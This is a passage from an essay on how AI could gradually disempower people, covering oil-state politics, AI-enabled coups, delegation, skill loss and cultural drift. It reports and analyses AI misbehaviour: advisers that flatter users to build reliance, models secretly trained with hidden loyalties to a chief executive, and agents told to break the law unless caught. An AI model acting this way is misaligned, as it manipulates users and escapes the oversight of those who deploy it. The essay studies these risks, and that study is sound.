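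Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, a total of 2,183 observations of a country in a given year. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated this equation:

Regime(t) = a + b₁·Oil(t−5) + b₂·Minerals(t−5) + b₃·log Income(t−5) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·Regime(t−5) + year effects.

Oil is the value of a country's fuel exports as a percentage of GDP five years earlier. The other terms account for mineral exports, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's own earlier score and worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War. The estimate for b₁ was −0.0346, so each additional percentage point of oil exports went with a score about 0.03 lower. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil went with a fall of 0.49 points, and oil reliance as high as Kuwait's went with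 a fall of about 1.5 points.

Food and other farm exports did not have this effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers rather than the state. An economy run by AI would resemble an oil field more than a farm in the number of people it needs.

The evidence that taxes explain the effect is weaker. Countries that relied more on personal and company taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the oil coefficient by only 17%. The effect of taxes also faded after two or three years, which led Ross to conclude that people respond to tax rises immediately or not at all. He also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy. Accounting for military spending reduced the oil coefficient by only 6%. If oil states neglected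 their citizens' wishes mainly because they didn't need their taxes, these figures would probably be larger.

A more basic problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways that Ross did not measure. Researchers can reduce this problem with fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this. Haber and Menaldo (2011) addressed the same problem in a much larger study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using data from 1800 to 2006, they followed countries before and after they came to rely on resources, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian.

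Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the oil profit. Governments in developing countries then took control of their oil industries, and from about 1980 Andersen and Ross find a pronounced negative effect. Lall, who filled gaps in the data statistically, also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. This timing is relevant to AI because it suggests that a valuable resource weakens a government's ties to its citizens once the government itself receives the money.

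Two broader surveys support a moderate version of the claim. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied by region and institutions. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Ross also argues against the reverse explanation, that bad government causes oil dependence. Companies avoid exploring in badly governed countries, so those countries should have less oil on record if oil did not harm government.

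Other researchers doubt that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small Gulf states introduce survivorship bias, because the data include these unusual survivors but not comparable states that disappeared. When they correct for this, they find no curse. Latin American oil producers have become democratic, and oil may have helped some new democracies last.

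Ross's original results give this criticism some support, since adding a separate term for the Arabian Peninsula reduced his oil coefficient by about 60%, though the coefficient remained statistically significant. The most defensible conclusion is that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power under some conditions. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is mixed, and those countries matter most to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that citizens could lose influence they now have.

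### Norway and Kuwait

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and had parliamentary government and universal suffrage long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. Its government saves oil revenue in a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norwegians still pay substantial taxes on their income and purchases, and the country needs their work, so the government did not stop depending on them when it became rich.

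Kuwait's ruling family once relied on local merchants for money. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwait charges its citizens no personal income tax, and most employed citizens work for the state. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the period since 1963, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens continued to receive generous public benefits. Most of the country's residents are foreign workers, who do much of the private-sector work and cannot vote.

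Kuwait and Norway differ in more than their institutions. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 46% of GDP in Kuwait and 13% in Norway, so Norway was never a full rentier state. It was also already fairly rich. Ross estimated that starting to export $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. This should reassure people in rich democracies, though $10 billion is small compared with what AI might add to their economies.

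The comparison between AI and oil is imperfect because oil money goes to the state mostly through exports, royalties and state-owned companies, whereas private firms now earn most of the income from AI. A government that taxed a few such firms would depend on their owners, who could demand favours in return or move elsewhere. Influence might then pass to shareholders and executives rather than to officials. If the finding about the 1970s also applies to AI, the rentier problem would become serious mainly in countries whose governments own the AI or capture most of its profits.

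Oil replaces only tax revenue. A Gulf monarchy still needs people to run its ministries, police its streets and carry its weapons, even if it recruits many of them abroad. Kuwait's reliance on foreigners who cannot vote is closer to an automated state than its reliance on oil is, although those foreigners can still go home. An AI-run state could replace tax revenue, officials and soldiers at once, which no oil state has done. Studies of oil might therefore underestimate the effect of AI, but they don't show by how much.

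### *The Intelligence Curse*

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that once AI can do people's work, powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some resource-rich states neglect citizens whose labour they do not need. They focus more than Kulveit and colleagues do on what companies and governments would gain from looking after people.

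In Drago and Laine's account, a firm that can buy AI labour first stops hiring junior staff, then replaces the layers above them, and finally replaces senior management. Young people lose the jobs that would have given them skills and savings, so talent no longer gives someone without money a way to rise. As wages disappear, governments collect more of their revenue from AI firms and have less reason to pay for services such as schools. Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. They see Norway as evidence that strong institutions can resist such incentives, and they want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

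One weakness of this argument is that governments already spend heavily on people who produce little taxable income. Pensions are among the largest budget items in many rich democracies. Pensioners receive them because they vote, they paid contributions, and their children would object if they went hungry. If votes alone can protect pensioners, they might also protect a whole population without jobs.

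Drago and Laine could reply that today's pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, and who are their relatives and expect pensions of their own. Nobody knows how well a pension system would survive if every voter were a pensioner. Even so, a government that still had to win fair elections would have a strong reason to pay voters, whatever they contributed to the economy. Their argument therefore also requires that elections stop constraining rulers, for example because rulers can safely ignore the results or because citizens can no longer tell what their government is doing.

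Someone could also accept that most people would lose their bargaining power but doubt that they would become poor, since a small share of a vastly larger output would be enough to support them. This is a good objection to forecasts of mass poverty, but if it is right, people are more likely to lose power while remaining prosperous. On this view, the main danger is that power concentrates in a small group of people, which could happen much faster than the decline Drago and Laine describe.

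### Seizure of power with AI staff

People who try to seize a state illegally need many others to cooperate, and several attempts have failed because people refused. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers began a general strike, and the new government collapsed within days. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law that night.

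Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. A head of government might replace officers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. A president with such systems would not have needed to persuade soldiers to enter the National Assembly in Seoul.

The plotters might also come from outside the government. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve the company's chief executive, and the army might later buy that model to control its drones. The drones would pass every test and obey their commanders until the coup. If the company used its models to build later ones, the later ones could inherit the hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a small group could have exclusive use of the most capable systems. For a few months,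 its members might have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, weapons designers and hackers while their opponents had much weaker tools.

In each case the plot needs fewer people. Suppose each participant independently has a 2% chance of refusing in a way that ruins the plot. A plot with 100 participants then has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of avoiding such a refusal, while one with five has about a 90% chance. Real refusals are not independent, since one officer's refusal encourages others. That makes large conspiracies hard to predict, but it doesn't help stop a plot that only five people know about.

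No one has yet attempted such a coup, and the most serious version requires AI that can reliably do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. The plotters would need only enough obedient machines to defeat the people and systems that resisted, not a fully automated army. People outside the plot could still have a chance to stop it if they controlled data centres, fuel and repair workshops, at least until AI ran those too.

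Soldiers have used their discretion to carry out coups as well as prevent them, which weakens the case for keeping people in every post. In 1920, the German army's leaders declined to fire on rebels attempting a coup. An army of AI systems that obeyed the constitution and refused unlawful orders from anyone could be safer than a human one. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build AI with such limits and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. Whether the limits hold depends on who can retrain the systems, because a president who could change them overnight with a software update would not need to win soldiers' support.

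## How decisions pass to AI through advice and delegation

Decisions can also pass to AI without any conspiracy, if officials keep taking its good advice until they can no longer do the work without that help.

### A city budget in four stages

In a hypothetical city, an elected council votes on the budget. The city's finance office first uses AI as a tool to forecast tax revenue and find errors in spreadsheets, while the staff decide how much to request for buses and libraries. A few years later, the office also asks the AI what the city should spend. The AI recommends closing two fire stations to pay for more nurses. The staff check its reasons, and the council hires the nurses but keeps the fire stations. The AI is now giving advice, but the council still makes the decision and can tell good advice from bad.

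Later the council delegates. It sets some goals and a spending limit, and the system moves money between departments every week without anyone's approval. This works well, so the city doesn't replace finance staff when they retire. Eventually the council loses the ability to take the decision back. It could vote to have people write the next budget, but only three people remain in the finance office, and none of them has ever written a budget. The city's contracts and payments also depend on figures that the AI updates every week.

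The council has the same legal powers at every stage, but losing the AI overnight would have very different effects. A city that used it as a tool would have slower forecasts, and one that took its advice would have to think more for itself. A city that had delegated to it would need some difficult months to hire and reorganise, and at the last stage the city would have no budget.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell when advice has turned into delegation. A council that approves every AI recommendation after ten minutes of discussion has in practice delegated its decisions, regardless of its rules.

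### Advice that deepens reliance

People working on AI safety have long discussed "boxing" an AI, which means letting it answer questions but not act. The hope is that such a system is safe because people can always ignore its answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of how that safety could wear away.

In each round of the model, a person acts as the adviser directs with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

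ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)·ε(t) + η·(1 − ε(t)).

η measures how strongly the adviser's latest message builds reliance, and δ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round. The factor 1 − ε(t) slows growth as the person approaches complete reliance. If every message has an η of 0.1 and the person starts with no reliance, the values change as follows.

| Round | Reliance if none fades | Reliance if 5% fades each round |
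|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.535 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.641 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.667 |

If the adviser in the right-hand column stopped building reliance after round 10, reliance would fall from 0.535 to about 0.32 over the next ten rounds.

Reliance in this sense is lower than the share of recommendations a person accepts. Suppose ε is 0.5, and the city council would have chosen the recommended amount for 60% of budget items anyway. It then adopts 80% of the recommendations, 50% because it defers and 30% because it agrees. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a council has stopped deciding for itself.

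Oberman then asks when an adviser would gain from building reliance. He assumes that its reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it more rate the same answer more highly. Each round it can give the most helpful answer, which adds nothing to reliance, or a slightly less useful but more flattering one, which adds some. Flattery loses an amount of approval c at once and earns α in every later round for each unit of reliance it adds. The adviser also has a level of patience γ, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. Flattery pays only if γ is above

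γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

If α is 1, c and η are both 0.1 and reliance does not fade, this threshold is 0.5. An adviser with a patience of 0.45 always gives the helpful answer. One with a patience of 0.55 flatters for two rounds, which raises ε to 0.19, and then stops because less reliance remains to gain. One with a patience of 0.9 keeps flattering until ε is about 0.89.

The length of the relationship can matter as much as the adviser's design. In another of Oberman's examples, flattery builds reliance more slowly (η is 0.01), γ is 0.95, and the user's reliance returns to zero after each session. Flattering in the first round brings an immediate loss of 0.1 and a later gain of about 0.097 in a 15-round session, or about 0.102 in a 16-round session. With the same adviser and user, the best strategy therefore includes some flattery in 16-round sessions but none in 15-round sessions.

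This is a problem for safety checks that developers run only at launch. Suppose a rule forbids any message that would shift the user's behaviour by more than the current ε. No message can shift it by more than that, so the rule allows every message while ε grows. Oberman proves that developers who know the user's reliance at launch, but not how long the relationship will matter, cannot usefully limit their estimate of how much control the user may lose later.

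He finds two safeguards that work better. A cap on reliance that the adviser cannot change limits how much the person can lose from then on, and frequent resets can remove the adviser's incentive to flatter. Neither reverses the effects of advice people have already followed. For example, neither would recover a reservoir that a city had sold on the adviser's recommendation.

Oberman also considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen. The person loses nothing in practice, but the higher ε is, the less they could secure if the adviser turned against them. In his simplest example, someone with an ε of 0.9 could guarantee only a tenth of the value they could obtain alone. Like a prosperous population without influence, that person lives well for as long as the adviser stays benevolent.

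Nobody has measured the quantities in these examples, and the proofs depend on several assumptions. The result about flattery assumes that approval rises with reliance. The result that more reliance always means less control assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. People in the model can only obey or carry on as before, which excludes a councillor who reads a forecast of falling bus revenue and writes her own new plan. Oberman leaves out changes in what people want and in how well they manage alone. He also models one relationship rather than a society, where the officials who enforce a cap may rely on AI themselves.

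The model may be too optimistic in assuming, in its flattery example, that helpful answers add nothing to reliance. Oberman's introduction describes a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right. If accuracy alone builds reliance, people could come to depend on an adviser that had no reason to flatter them.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence on whether people approve of advice that weakens their judgement. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote it with two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

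Researchers who studied AI transcripts call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself.

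A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. In the actions category, a user who asks whether to send a message now but keeps the final say counts as mild, while one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreement even when the human chose "moderate".

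Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Although such cases are rare, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In many of the worst cases, users asked Claude to judge a partner's character or write a message to them, and accepted the result with little change. Claude mostly gave this kind of guidance because users asked for it.

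The researchers also found signs that disempowerment had actually happened, in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

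This fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, although the people who choose to rate conversations may not be typical. A more direct test gave weaker support. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers used one to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts they had designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. This hardly changed how often the answers took over that judgement. Training with the preference model might therefore fail to discourage such answers, but the model didn't strongly favour them.

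In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Anthropic had recently released new models, but the increase took several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or better models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

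These results are weak evidence about whether society is losing control. They cover only one company's consumer chatbot, and each conversation was assessed separately, so they cannot show whether a person became more dependent over a year. They also measure distortion rather than lost influence. If every city councillor in a country asked Claude for a budget and received accurate figures that matched their values, every conversation could be rated "none", even if nobody in the country could write a budget without Claude anymore.

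The researchers suggest one way individual cases could add up. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the work they produce reflects their values less well. More of the economy and culture would then come from people working with AI. This link to the wider argument is plausible, but the conversations don't test it.

### How skills disappear

A council that wants its budget back needs people who can write one. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how a population could lose such skills. They assume that learning requires some existing skill, that it requires practice, and that unused skills fade. In slightly rearranged form, their equations are

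dH/dt = a(H + r)(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + pD].

H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. K is the AI's capability. The speeds of learning and forgetting are set by a and f, while g sets how strongly people respond to the AI being better than they are, and p sets how much they copy one another. A small number, r, lets people learn again from nothing.

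The threshold comes from the square brackets. If g and p are equal, as in the main simulations, delegation grows whenever human capability (H) is less than the AI's capability (K) plus the share of work already delegated (D). Suppose a group of accountants has a capability of 0.95 and delegates 10% of its work. If the AI's capability is 0.80, K + D is 0.90, so the accountants delegate less over time and keep their skills through practice. If the AI's capability is 0.90, K + D is 1.00, so they delegate more and practise less. Their skill then falls, which makes delegating more attractive. If losing skill didn't lead people to delegate more, capability would decline more steadily as AI improved.

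In simulations of 100 people, average human capability stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85 and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore put the threshold at about 0.85. In the equations alone, the threshold is 1, so skilled people who delegate little would be safe until AI fully matched them. The simulated threshold is lower because random variation pushes some people past the tipping point early, so it depends partly on how the simulation represents chance.

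Park and colleagues estimated each forgetting rate from only one observed decline, so the equation would have fitted any decline.

Three of the four main cases are also hard to interpret. Students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students in an exam taken without it, but they may have learned less rather than forgotten more. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues infer a 30% loss of spatial memory over three years from a correlation of −0.68, but a correlation doesn't determine the size of a loss. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

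The remaining case is a clinical study of colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find polyps. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after, and covered 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is the 21% relative decline that Park and colleagues use.

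The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked the same months without ever using AI. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced were different people, and something else at the centres may have changed. Doctors used to AI marking polyps may have searched less carefully on days without it, a habit that practice might correct quickly. Park and colleagues also assume that the doctors used AI continuously, but the centres decided by date which examinations would use it. The result justifies testing for skill loss in medicine but only weakly supports a precise forgetting rate.

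Park and colleagues also fitted their equation for skill to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international school test. Using three parameters and each country's internet use, the equation explained about 95% of the variation across 102 scores. Internet use is a poor stand-in for delegating work to AI, and school reforms or the pandemic could also have affected scores. Park and colleagues accept that the fit doesn't establish cause. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, since the data provide evidence only about how fast skills fade.

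Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible is doubtful even within the model. They write that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time steps to regain a capability of 0.5 after giving up AI. Solving their learning equation with the same values gives about 92 steps. With full delegation and their standard forgetting rate, capability falls from 1 to 0.05 in about 100 steps, so people who stopped delegating completely could recover about as fast as they had declined. A better reason to expect lasting dependence is that, in the model, people won't stop delegating while a more capable AI is available.

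Compulsory practice helps only partly. In simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their average capability from about 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues emphasise that this is a 92% increase, but it is still less than a third of full competence. People might instead use the time they save to get better at something else. In a version of the model with two skills, this happens while AI is good at only one of them, but both skills collapse once AI is good at both.

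People can lose a skill without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. A city, however, would lose influence if nobody there could tell whether a budget drawn up by AI served the residents.

### Systems that people can switch off but cannot do without

Suppose that engineers solve a problem that has long worried AI safety researchers, so that even powerful AI systems can be built to shut down when asked and not to resist. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes eight ways in which humanity could still lose its influence permanently. In five of them, the wrong people hold the switch or it stops working:

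- A small group controls the only systems that matter.
- People give up the switch deliberately, perhaps because they think the AI deserves protection or fear that somebody else will misuse the switch.
- The law gives AI systems a right not to be shut down.
- Developers later build less obedient systems, which take power.
- A culture shaped by AI turns against shutdown.

In the other three, people still have a working switch but cannot afford to use it.

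The most direct reason is cost. Suppose the city's AI wastes $20 million a year on things residents don't want, and returning to a human-run budget would cause $300 million of disruption. Switching back would pay for itself after 15 years, but the councillors face an election within four. Each council has a reason to leave the problem to the next, and switching back would cost more as more services came to depend on the system. GideonF adds that people who profit from the arrangement would lobby to keep it and could exaggerate the danger of a shutdown.

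Competition can make turning off an AI too damaging, even for a short time. A freight company that turns off its AI for a week to correct its priorities may lose customers to a company that doesn't. If this keeps happening, the surviving companies will be those that never turn off their AI. This argument applies better to firms and armies than to cities, because few residents would move away over a month of slow budgeting.

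Competitors could avoid this by all shutting down together, but each would gain by carrying on while the others stopped. GideonF compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. On this account, automated organisations could run for a very long time without the loss of control being permanent, provided people could still agree to stop them. The loss becomes permanent if people fail to coordinate well enough before some irreversible change.

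One objection is that obedient AI could help people prepare for its removal. The council could order the system to train new staff, simplify the contracts and hand back one department at a time, which might cost far less than $300 million. This could work well for a city that starts early, if the AI gives honest advice. But the city would still have to pay people every year to do work that the AI does better, and each council could save money by cutting their jobs.

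The council might keep control without bringing back human budgeting if it could switch to a rival system, as the ministers could with their electricity system. It would need people who could judge whether the rival was better, and the rival would have to take over without stopping payments.

In the comments on GideonF's post, David Manheim questions how much control people have to lose. He points out that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already cannot reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre, let alone quickly. Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and he thinks AI has had little to do with either. The AI researcher David Krueger replies that this claim about AI has not been true for the last couple of years. He adds that older technologies for processing information and predicting people's behaviour also helped turn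 money into influence.

Manheim's objection makes it harder to measure what AI changes. Cities already sign pension agreements and 30-year contracts that later councils cannot afford to break, so an expensive reversal does not by itself show that AI has taken control. A fairer measure would be how much more time and money the same reversal takes after a city has delegated its budget to AI.

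## How human values could change when AI shapes culture

Even if a city could manage without an AI running its budget, its residents would still have to want control back. What they want depends partly on the stories, news and advice they grew up with, and AI now writes a growing share of these.

### Value drift and moral learning

Value drift occurs when the values that guide people or institutions change in ways that nobody chose and that they might not endorse on reflection. Moral learning also changes values, but people adopt the new view because they have found something wrong with the old one. For example, some British readers turned against the slave trade after reading former slaves' accounts of it.

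A change is not drift merely because it would have shocked earlier generations. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Three questions are more useful:

- Would earlier people have accepted the change if they had known what later people know and had time to think about it?
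- Did people change their minds because of reasons, or because of pressure such as fear, status or constant repetition?
- Could people reverse the change if they came to regret it?

The answers can conflict, as they do for the end of footbinding in China. Families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, largely to help them marry, and most had stopped by the mid-twentieth century. The blog post *An interesting paper on cultural evolution* describes research that attributes the decline partly to footbinding becoming a sign of low status. Many mothers who had bound their daughters' feet would probably have welcomed the change on reflection, because they knew how much it hurt. Later generations could also have revived the custom. But families that stopped to avoid looking backward were responding to pressure, even if others stopped because they thought the practice cruel.

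The change was good, but status does not reliably lead to good changes. It had earlier helped footbinding spread from the elite to ordinary families. The first question therefore helps judge where a society has ended up, while the other two help judge whether its people still control its direction.

### When ideas no longer depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as "cultural variants" that compete to spread. Until now, people have had to invent each variant, like it and pass it on, which has limited the harm it could do. Useful variants, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, tended to spread because they helped the people who adopted them, while variants that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when other communities outcompeted it.

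The second limit has always been loose. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of Nazism, which spread among Germans and led them to kill many millions of people and to die in the millions themselves. Scholars also disagree about how much competition between groups shapes culture. Richerson and colleagues argue that it helps explain why people cooperate. Krasnow and Delton reply in *The sketch is blank* that there is no evidence for this. If Krasnow and Delton are right, AI would remove less protection than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, though cultural variants would still have needed people to like them.

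AI could take over inventing, choosing and passing on ideas. Suppose that a streaming service uses AI to write family dramas:

1. **Variation.** The AI writes thousands of plots. In 99% of them, grown-up children visit their widowed mother. In the other 1%, an AI companion looks after her and the children rarely come. Nobody at the company planned this second type of plot.
2. **Selection.** Another AI promotes whatever people watch for longest. The companion plots relieve viewers' guilt, so they do slightly better, and each one leads to 10% more imitations than an ordinary plot.
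3. **Transmission.** Later models learn from the popular dramas. Advice apps built on these models then tell real families that a weekly visit is unnecessary.

Each round multiplies the ratio of companion plots to ordinary ones by 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two types are equally common after about 48 rounds, and companion plots make up 99% after about 96. Reaching the halfway point would take 11 months if AI completed a round every week. Human writers who needed a year for each round would take almost half a century, which would give lonely mothers time to object. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this speed separately from what AI selects, because societies need time to recognise a harmful idea and learn to resist it.

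A small amount of human selection could stop the change. If editors rejected one in ten companion plots in every round, the ratio of companion plots to other plots would be multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and companion plots would slowly disappear. Without the editors, families might adopt a new view of what they owe their parents because stories expressing it kept people watching. The mothers might be very well looked after, and some families might have reached the same view by thinking about it, but the view could spread without anyone thinking it through.

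Kulveit and colleagues offer a real example on a much smaller scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and both became training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI to another. It is only weak evidence that people cannot control such patterns, because Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating, and companies now usually modify their products to suppress it.

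People have reasons to let AI take a larger role in culture. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and AI-made entertainment is cheap and personal. Once enough conversation passes through AI, people who avoid AI miss out. Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties with one another than before, but remain marginal in the countries around them. In a worse case, AI systems could sustain a movement hostile to humans after it had lost most of its human followers.

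### Selection among AI systems

The AI systems that write dramas and give advice also compete with one another. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape them because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, which don't require genes. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others.

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents different rules. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He also expects AI generations to become very short, so much selection could happen within one human lifetime.

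Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of any trait. If copies are exact, its simple form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies made of each agent, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Let z be 1 for an agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it and 0 for one that never does. If half the agents are of each type, and companies make 1.2 copies of each lawbreaker but 1 of each law-abiding agent, the covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1. The lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation.

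The equation does not predict which agents companies will copy. If customers avoid lawbreaking agents and companies make only 0.8 copies of each, the lawbreakers' share falls to about 44%. This is close to the main objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, where the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They argue that people choose which systems to copy and can favour obedience and gentleness, even in a ruthless market. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly. AI developers also borrow features from competitors and redesign systems in large steps, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

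This is a good reply to the prediction that competition will produce domineering machines. It is less reassuring about values, because the traits breeders select for may not be good for them or the animal. People bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, customers might keep paying for a companion app that flatters them and makes them feel guilty about cancelling. Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Unlike a dog, which has little effect on what its breeder wants next, an AI companion may also shape its owner's tastes every day.

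### Drift without AI

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that human culture is already drifting, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed many cultures whose customs worked badly, and neighbours replaced them. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures rarely die, and activists change norms quickly for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Hanson still expects competition to improve business methods and technology, which people can change individually, but he worries about norms that are hard for one person to change, such as those about marriage and children.

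His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose population has doubled about every 20 years, could eventually dominate. At that rate a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years, if it kept its customs and its children stayed.

Hanson thinks culture now faces too little selection, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will add selection that does not favour people. Hanson calls a custom maladaptive if the people who follow it eventually die out, whereas value drift concerns what people would endorse on reflection. A couple who decide after careful thought to have one child may be following a maladaptive custom without their values having drifted. Likewise, some of the activists he blames gave people good reasons to change their minds.

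The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raises a serious objection. If the Amish replace today's liberal culture, selection has worked as it should. Hanson's fears, such as less innovation and the loss of liberal values, make sense only to someone who already values innovation and liberalism. His argument would then be a warning that liberal societies have too few children to survive.

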